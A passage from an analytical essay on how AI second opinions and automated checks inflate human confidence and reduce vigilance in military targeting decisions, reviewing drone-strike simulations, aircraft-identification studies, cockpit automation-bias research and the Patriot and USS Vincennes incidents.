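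The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions a similar result from researchers at the Wharton business school. Their participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people working without AI. Failing to say "I don't know" would be especially harmful in targeting, where an analyst's doubt can trigger the presumption that a building is civilian.

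The evidence is weaker for tasks without a single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a work retreat or a camping trip. In their first study, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI-written plan, and those who declined gained more confidence in themselves. People who decline help may differ from people who accept it, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI plans or not.

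Colombatto and colleagues conclude from the second study that the AI plans raised people's confidence in themselves, but the effect looks small and fragile to me. Average self-confidence did not differ between the two groups. The link between confidence before and after the task was slightly weaker among people who saw AI plans, which would fit a gain mostly among those who started out unsure. The AI plans also did not affect confidence on a later event that everyone planned alone. So AI advice doesn't always make people much surer of themselves, and the large effect in the film experiments may depend on people starting with little idea of the answer.

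### Why agreement reassures people

The most natural explanation, though it seems incomplete, is that people treat agreement as independent confirmation. Two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other are better than one, and most people learn this long before they encounter witnesses who share a source. If this explained the whole effect, telling people about the shared source should remove it. The effect persisted even though Yaniv and colleagues told their participants how they had selected the estimates, and even though participants in the consensus experiments could often name the shared expert.

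People therefore seem to know about the dependence and fail to use it. Yaniv and colleagues propose that people focus on how consistent the opinions are at the expense of how they depend on each other. That makes sense, because consistency is easy to see, while allowing for dependence requires imagining what the advisers would have said if the truth had been different. Reminders may help a little. When Yousif and colleagues asked participants to identify the sources before giving their ratings, an analysis that excluded the most extreme ratings found that participants partly discounted the shared source. A note in a target file that reads "both assessments use the same imagery" is therefore probably worth including but unlikely to be enough.

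Agreement may also make a judgement feel easy, and people may mistake that ease for accuracy. When opinions conflict, people have to decide which to believe, but they can stop deliberating when the opinions match. This could explain why random calorie estimates improved accuracy without raising confidence, and why a three-to-two split among AI advisers lowered confidence on two of the three tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer may end deliberation too early, but they also list other possible causes, including trust in the AI, and their experiments can't separate these. Researchers could do so by giving people the same AI answer in fluent and clumsy wording, or by telling some participants how often the AI agrees with mistakes.

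Social pressure seems less important. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether they felt pressure from the AI, and the average ratings were all below 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone didn't measurably change how much people relied on them. A plain line of text in a brief could therefore be about as persuasive as a talking assistant.

### The objection that people ignore advice

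Psychologists who study advice have long complained that people give it too little weight. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, report that people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. Averaging the two opinions would often be more accurate.

People can favour an estimate because they believe it is their own. In one of the researchers' experiments, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw another person's estimates. For one country, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own earlier answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. About three quarters didn't notice, and those participants still favoured the number they believed was theirs. They can't have been relying on good reasons for it, because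 they had never chosen it. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a related failure, in which people accept that an adviser is generally better than they are but decide that the current case is an exception.

If people are this stubborn, a commander might seem more likely to ignore an AI check than to trust it too much. But these experiments measure how people respond to disagreement. Trouche and colleagues calculate the weight of advice as

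weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

When the adviser gives the same answer as the participant, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the researchers had to drop 16 such trials from this experiment. Agreement can't move the participant's answer closer to the adviser's. It can only change how sure the participant feels, which the weight doesn't measure.

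Ignoring disagreement makes confidence inflation worse, as with the staff who explain away every objection. Even partial discounting has a large effect. If a commander who starts at 70% accepts the same checker's agreement in full but moves only a quarter of the way when it disagrees, average confidence ends up at 79%, nine points higher than the record supports.

It is less certain how often people behave this way with AI checks. Patients in the Penn State study did react to disagreement, as did the people who saw split panels of three AI advisers. The discounting also depends on having an opinion to defend. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who hadn't first formed their own opinion used other people's in a largely unbiased way. A commander may have no earlier opinion to defend if the brief that introduces a target already contains the analyst's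 conclusion and the checker's agreement.

### When a rise is justified

People should still take agreement into account. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations and mathematical arguments in *How wise is the crowd* to show that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers converge tend to be more accurate. Under those conditions, someone who knows nothing else about the advisers can reasonably trust them more because they agree.

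Agreement can justify a large rise in confidence. Participants in the panel experiments were right about 64% of the time, and each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a participant whose answer matched a single adviser's would be right about 81% of the time, a rise of 17 points. Unanimous panels raised people's confidence by six to nine points if we treat the seven-point scale as running from 0% to 100%. The comparison is crude, partly because the six-to-nine-point figure includes cases where the panel contradicted the participant, but these people's confidence may have risen less than the evidence justified. By contrast, almost any rise was too much with the selected calorie estimates and the expert quoted four times.

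Agreement also tends to be stronger evidence when a question has more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong must agree with each other, so in the earlier example, two independent judges who were each right 70% of the time were right in only 84% of the cases where they agreed. If the same judges face a question with ten possible answers, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, they rarely make the same mistake and are right about 98% of the time when they agree. So if an analyst and a checker separately conclude that a building is a radio relay station, their agreement can justify more confidence than if both had answered "military". The gain shrinks if the building looks so much like a relay station that everyone who gets it wrong makes the same mistake.

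## Experiments with simulated decisions to kill

The experiments on food, films and the economy don't show whether people would respond to agreement the same way if they thought a mistake could kill someone. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put people in charge of an imaginary armed drone and gave them a robot partner whose opinions were random. The robot's agreement carried no information, so any confidence that people gained from it was inflation.

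### The drone task

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their predictions and methods before collecting data. The first had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults, who took part online.

Each participant sent the drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to remember whether it had been marked "enemy" or "ally" and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). The robot then gave its opinion, which matched the participant's half the time regardless of who was right. Participants chose and rated their confidence again, heard the robot comment on their choice, and either fired a missile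 or withdrew. They received no feedback on whether they had been right.

To get participants to take the decisions seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs.

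| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choices that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Average confidence in the first choice | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Change in confidence after the robot agreed | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final choices that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

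A decision counted as reversed if someone who first said "enemy" then withdrew, or someone who first said "ally" then fired. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer at least about 98% of the time. Those who thought the robot was more intelligent gained more confidence when it agreed.

The robot's body made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, people reversed 68% of their identifications when a projected humanoid disagreed, and 65% when a box-like machine disagreed in a line of text.

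### What sixteen points amount to

The robot agreed with half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of its agreement was 1. In the first experiment, however, agreement raised confidence from about 55 to about 71. If we read those numbers as probabilities, the odds rose from 55/45, or 1.22, to 71/29, or 2.45. People therefore responded as if the likelihood ratio were about 2, and the second experiment gives the same result. A checker would have a ratio of 2 if, for example, it agreed with 80% of correct judgements and 40% of wrong ones.

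This response may have been sensible given what participants believed. An independent robot that was right two times out of three would have a ratio of 2, and nobody had told participants how good this one was. In the second experiment, they gave its ability at the task an average rating of 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. It would have been very hard for them to infer that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. If a participant and an independent robot are each right 72% of the time, they agree on about 60% of images, which is about seven out of 12, compared with six for a robot that disagrees half the time. A commander who has never seen a checker's record would be in much the same position.

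The robot's agreement raised people's confidence but did not clearly make them overconfident. In the first experiment, people should have been right about 72% of the time after the robot agreed, because it agreed at random and they then almost always kept their answers. Their confidence in those cases was about 71. If those ratings are read as percentage chances of being right, people started out underconfident, and the robot's random agreement happened to raise their confidence to about the right level. In the second experiment, their confidence after agreement was about 72, but they were right only about 65% of the time, so they were overconfident by about seven points.

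However, the scale wasn't a probability scale. On a question with two answers, anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right should pick the other one. Yet people in the first experiment who later reversed their choice had given it an average confidence of 49. They were probably rating how sure they felt, with low numbers meaning something like a guess. If 0 means a 50% chance of being right and 100 means certainty, 55 becomes 78% and 71 becomes 86%. On that reading, people in both experiments were overconfident before the robot gave any opinion, and the implied ratio drops to about 1.7.

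So the experiments can't settle whether the AI's agreement made people overconfident, because the answer depends on how the confidence scale is read. On either reading, they do show that agreement inflated confidence, assuming only that people gave higher numbers when they felt surer.

Even counting the cases where the AI disagreed, its uninformative advice raised people's average confidence and lowered their accuracy. When it disagreed, most people switched, and they ended up about as confident in the new answer as they had been in the old one, or more so. Those who didn't switch lost only eight or nine points of confidence. Weighting the published averages by how often each case occurred gives an average final confidence of about 62 in the first experiment, up from 55, while accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%. In the second experiment, confidence rose from 56 to about 64 and accuracy fell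 from 65% to about 53%.

### Did agreement lead to more firing?

The robot's disagreement clearly affected what people did with the missile, but the evidence that its agreement did is much weaker. Participants didn't make a firing decision before the robot gave its opinion, and no group did the task without a robot. The experiments therefore can't show whether the robot's agreement made someone who said "enemy" more likely to fire than they would have been alone.

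The rules of the game also left little room for extra confidence to change decisions. Sparing an enemy and killing an ally both led to innocent deaths. If the two errors are about equally bad, a participant should fire whenever "enemy" is more likely than "ally", so anyone who has chosen "enemy" should already be willing to fire. A commander who needs "reasonable certainty" has a higher threshold. Suppose a commander will order a strike on a building only at 70% confidence and starts at 55%. A meaningless agreement from a checker that adds sixteen percentage points would be enough to trigger the strike. Agreement might therefore matter more in a real approval process than it did in the game, although this inference rests on the arithmetic of thresholds rather than on participants' behavior.

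In both experiments, people who had first said "ally" were less likely to reverse their identifications and their missile decisions than people who had first said "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that bad AI advice to harm may be less persuasive than bad AI advice to hold back. That would offer some protection if an AI argued for a strike that an analyst doubted, but not if the analyst already favoured the strike and the AI agreed.

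### How far the drone results carry over

The researchers write that they did not intend to model how the military identifies targets. Their participants were untrained civilians who saw the evidence for less than a second, whereas an analyst can usually look at an image again.

The team also deliberately made the task "doable but hard", as Holbrook puts it in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results. They tested the images in advance so that people would be unsure enough to consider the robot's opinion but sure enough to have some reason to resist it. The reversal rates therefore partly reflect the task's difficulty, and an easier task would probably have produced lower ones. No group answered twice without the robot's input, so some of the sixteen points could come from having a second chance to think.

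Participants received no feedback, which was more realistic. With feedback, they might have learned within a few dozen images that the robot was useless.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most judgements, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. As in the drone experiments, the recommendations were right or wrong at random.

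People switched in 23% of the cases where they received a recommendation. Participants in the drone experiments reversed about 30% and 35% of their identifications overall, so the gap is fairly modest. The higher figures from those experiments, 58% and 67%, cover only the cases where the robot disagreed.

How often people switched depended on what they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this. The estimate for the top is based on few people, though, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached roughly 0.9.

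Participants who got every practice image right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People also switched slightly more often when the researchers described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training", even though its advice was no better.

The experiment can't show confidence inflation, because Horowitz and Kahn recorded only whether people switched.

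### Cadets and soldiers

Military training might make people harder to sway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who did the same aircraft task in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When an AI gave wrong advice on one of the easier images, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences.

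That is encouraging, but training may not be the reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, and adjusting for this difference in skill is crude because there were only five practice images. The public survey also dates from 2022, before many people had used AI systems like today's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

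They also conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, with rejections in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The researchers counted anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as rejecting it, and their trial count matches the total for all the easier trials with an AI, including those where the AI agreed with the person. Since the AI was right only about half the time, 44% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, most of those cadets had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them.

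Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparison group barely responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but the advice was equally random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a difference in wording that was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

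An Australian experiment found no influence at all. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainees clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. (With 81 people, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.)

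The results are fairly consistent with people relying on an AI mainly when they can't see the answer themselves. The AI had no detectable influence when a rifle or camera was visible on video, some when aircraft were partly hidden, and a great deal when the evidence was no longer visible. These experiments differ in many other ways, but Horowitz and Kahn also found within their own study that people switched more often on harder images. Judging what a building is for is among the harder tasks, since analysts mostly have to infer it.

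The largest military experiments suggest that personnel distrust AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system that the military uses. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who conducted the experiments with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, and that more detailed information eliminated this difference.

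This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will defer to any machine. But the study compares an AI with a human as the source of a proposed strike, whereas an AI checker gives a second opinion on a strike that has already been proposed. In a hypothetical example, officers might approve 70% of strikes that an analyst proposes, 60% of those that an AI proposes and 85% of those that both support. These officers would be more averse to the AI than to the analyst, but the AI's agreement with the analyst would still make them more likely to attack. Similarly, officers' greater acceptance of the AI when it gives more detail is an improvement only if the detail helps them separate its good recommendations from its bad ones. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

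Research on experienced officers has mostly asked about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. However, people's stated trust in an adviser may be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and gave no new facts. Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 49% changed their answer, compared with 48% of those with a human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so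 again. Several cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they did not trust its moral judgement, but as a group their answers shifted just as far as those of cadets with a human adviser.

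## How a check can make people look less carefully: aviation and targeting

In most of the experiments so far, people answered first and then learned what the AI had concluded. A working analyst usually knows that a check is coming, and may search the file less thoroughly because of it. The analyst can then miss evidence before the checker has given an opinion, and the two together can do worse than the analyst would have done alone, even if the checker is good.

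### What a good checker can cost

Suppose planners have mistakenly nominated 100 civilian buildings as targets, and each file contains some sign of the mistake. A careful analyst working alone catches 90 of the mistakes and misses 10. The force then adds an AI checker that catches 80% of such mistakes, with errors independent of the analyst's. If the analyst stays just as careful, only two buildings get past both. If the analyst relaxes and catches only 50, ten get past both, as many as before the force added the checker. If the analyst relaxes this much and the checker catches only 60%, 20 get past both.

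The commander will probably be more confident because every file has now passed two reviews. In the earlier worked example, the checker's agreement raised confidence from 70% to 90%, but that 70% was the analyst's accuracy before the checker was introduced. If the analyst now searches less and is right only 55% of the time, the checker's agreement justifies only about 83% confidence. A commander who still assumes the old 70% accuracy will be seven points too confident, even though the checker is as good as its developer claimed.

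### When silence works as agreement

Many automated checks produce output only when they detect a problem. For example, a tool might search images of each nominated building and raise an alert if it finds signs of a school or clinic. When no alert appears, the analyst is likely to take this as confirmation that the building isn't protected.

When the tool doesn't flag a building, that can be good evidence that the building is military. Suppose the tool flags 80% of protected buildings and 10% of military ones. It then leaves 20% of protected buildings and 90% of military ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the building being military. But the analyst would see the same screen if the tool were switched off, had no recent images of the district, or had not been trained to recognise clinics. In those cases the ratio is 1, which means the absence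 of a flag is not evidence either way.

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with such systems. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it, as when an officer accepts a wrong "military" label. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because no alert flagged it, as when an officer overlooks a playground that the system didn't flag.

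### Pilots and a false fire warning

The best-known commission errors come from a flight simulator. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots who were used to computerised displays. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in the simulator, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported one during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

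The pilots knew the right procedure but didn't follow it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A pilot might reasonably act fast on a fire warning, since waiting could be worse than losing an engine, but these pilots didn't defend their decision that way.

When pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, Mosier and colleagues report. This is a problem for anyone investigating how carefully an officer reviewed a target. The officer may sincerely recall seeing confirmation in the imagery, and be more confident because of it, when the only evidence was the machine's message.

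The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But this may only be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully, so it only weakly supports the idea that reminding officers of their responsibility would make them check more.

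### Problems that no alert flagged

To find out whether an aid causes omission errors, researchers need to know how many problems people would have missed without it. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured this. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, and had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

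| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |

Overall, people with the aid responded correctly to five more events in every hundred than people without it. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a person who simply obeyed it would have scored about the same as the participants did, even though the participants had perfect gauges in front of them. Whether that gain was worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed events do, and an average score is a poor guide if one of those misses leads to a strike on a school.

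These participants did not consider the aid infallible, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility, or who believed it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds. An analyst could likewise express doubts about a checker and still leave part of the search to it.

Following the circle took up most of the participants' attention, so people with less to do might have watched the gauges more closely. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this field in 2010 and concluded that complacency about automation appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. A targeting staff with hundreds of files to get through seems to be in the conditions where complacency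 is most likely.

### Adding a second person, or a warning

Skitka's follow-up study found that adding a second person made no significant difference to how often people missed events or followed wrong instructions. In the study, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs with a similar aid. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people watched equally carefully and independently, and each missed 31% of unannounced events, both should miss fewer than 10%.

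The co-pilots in this study also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, which probably made it harder to watch the gauges. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, a small benefit from working in pairs could also have gone undetected. But there was apparently no large benefit, as there would have been if the two people had watched independently. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which professional crews of two also made these errors.

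The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Participants told they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Those told they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omissions. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

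So an order to verify, which is roughly what commanders get from the law of targeting, may change behaviour less than an explanation of how people fail to verify. A trained person can question a wrong instruction, but when no alert appears, nothing reminds them of their training.

### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

People who follow a computer's wrong instruction may never have checked the gauges, or they may have checked them and trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying a damaged twin-engine plane. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

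When the conflict between the gauges and the computer was described to people on paper, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes from this that people in the simulator probably hadn't looked at the gauges. This fits the theory that a check makes people search less, but answering questions on paper is very different from flying. Later laboratory work found that people sometimes do discount contradicting information, and sometimes look at it without taking it in. An analyst's log might therefore show that an image was open for a minute when the analyst had absorbed very little of it.

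### How false alarms change reliance

People adjust to an aid's mistakes. In Skitka's first experiment, participants who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds. Other experiments suggest that one visible failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of successes. This offers some protection in a cockpit, where pilots usually find out when a warning was false. But a force may never find out what building it struck, so a checker could keep making the same mistake without losing anyone's trust.

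False alarms and misses also have different effects. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) gave students a monitoring aid that was prone to one or the other. Misses mainly made people rely less on the aid when it gave no alert. False alarms did this too, but they also made people slower to act on alerts and hurt overall performance more.

This makes it hard to choose how sensitive a checker should be. If it flags many sound targets, analysts will learn to dismiss its warnings, including the correct ones. A developer can raise the threshold so that it rarely flags a target, but then it will miss more mistakes, and the absence of a warning will be weaker evidence that a target is sound. Analysts may respond to the rarer warnings by trusting the tool more.

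### Less effort but too little trust

Cockpit aids are simple and gauges are easy to read, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a language model on a task where people had to find the evidence themselves. They recruited 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and were told after every answer whether the statement was true.

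People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. In a second experiment, people who saw the AI's assessments searched 9% to 11% less overall than people who didn't.

But people also gave the AI too little weight. Whenever it put the chance that a statement was true above 69% or below 33%, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mostly to overconfidence in what people had found out for themselves. Of the statements that people rated as definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. (Professional radiologists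 in earlier work showed the opposite pattern.)

These findings are compatible. A person can do less research because an AI seems sure and then be too impressed by the little they did. An officer might skim a file after seeing the checker's answer and still feel that the decision rests on their own reading.

The lost effort did little harm here. The chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated very likely false. The cockpit effect was far larger, with the share of missed events rising from 3% to 41%. A likely reason is that the students gave up gauges that were always right, while the fact-checkers gave up a web search that left them wrong almost a third of the time even without an AI. The harm from lost attention depends on how good the person's own search would have been. If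 a proper look at the imagery would reveal a playground, the harm could be great.

Fact-checkers could also reasonably save effort when the AI was confident, because the researchers had calibrated its probabilities on similar statements and told participants so. A commander can't assume the same of an AI checker that nobody has calibrated on local buildings. An officer who skips the buildings it is confident about may miss some that it got wrong.

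The better a model is, the more tempting it is to stop checking its answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. They predict that people who saw its assessments and then made the final decision would get 83.0% right. On average, those people would be more accurate if they deferred to the model, but a commander whose reviewers defer gets only the model's opinion.

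### Sagan's argument about safeguards

Engineers often add redundant parts so that one can fail without causing a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the same reasoning led American officials to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons that also apply to AI checks.

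An added safeguard can introduce a common-mode error, which Sagan, quoted by Farnam Street, describes as "a fault that causes all the components to fail". For example, an extra guard might be an insider working for the attackers. If every targeting cell uses the same AI model, they could all share the same blind spot.

People may also shirk, because each expects someone else to catch the problem. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An analyst may leave the hard cases for the checker, while the officer who configures the checker assumes the analyst has handled them.

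Finally, people who feel protected may take on enough extra risk to outweigh the protection. A commander might approve strikes on less evidence, or accept shorter reviews, because an AI will check everything anyway. The AI check could then increase the number of wrongful strikes even if it never made anyone pay less attention to a particular file.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning without showing that extra guards would do harm. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn changed that assumption so that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where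 n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each, which gives these results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, even with heavy shirking, which modestly supports adding a single AI check. The gain would disappear if the analyst's effectiveness fell far enough, as in the example at the start of this section, or if the guards tended to fail together, which the formula doesn't account for. Bunn also points out that extra people can improve everyone's performance, for instance by making it possible to require two people for any critical task.

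Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. The third, overcompensation, didn't make the system backfire. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't measure how much real people shirk. Bunn proposed measuring this in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

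### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies objects on radar and can engage them largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American units made 11 engagements in all, and the other nine successfully intercepted ballistic missiles.

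In this case, the machine made the first assessment and the crew checked it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the crews had been "trained to trust the system's software", and that this design suited heavy missile attacks. But the crews faced only nine missile engagements, amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

Those figures help explain how trust could build up. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so crews could watch the system for weeks without seeing it endanger a friendly plane. But two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is right when it classifies something as an enemy missile, and watching uneventful flights is almost no help in judging that.

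A second safeguard may have failed too. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, but the Defense Science Board judged that this system "performed very poorly". A friendly plane whose equipment fails to answer looks the same to the crew as an enemy that can't answer, so the missing reply seems to confirm a hostile classification when the equipment may just not be working.

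Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the problem to long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never included this information. Units learned routine drills, often put inexperienced people in key positions, and had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley warns against blaming the crews, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

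The shootdowns are good evidence that nominal human supervision can fail to catch errors, but weaker evidence that automation made these crews less careful, because nobody can compare them with crews who did the same job without it. The Defense Science Board describes a complex chain of failures, including poor communications that could leave a battery "very much alone", so even a more attentive crew might have lacked the information to overrule the machine.

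### The USS Vincennes

Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship, which the investigators attributed to stress and the expectation of an attack.

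The captain heard reports that seemed to support each other, while the ship's computers had the accurate data. An automated check that compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude could have flagged the discrepancy in time. The Vincennes case therefore supports using AI checks in targeting, provided that they examine the evidence separately and that someone is willing to consider the discrepancies they find. Telling crews to trust computers less might have helped the Patriot operators, but it would not have saved the passengers on Flight 655.

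### Twenty seconds per target

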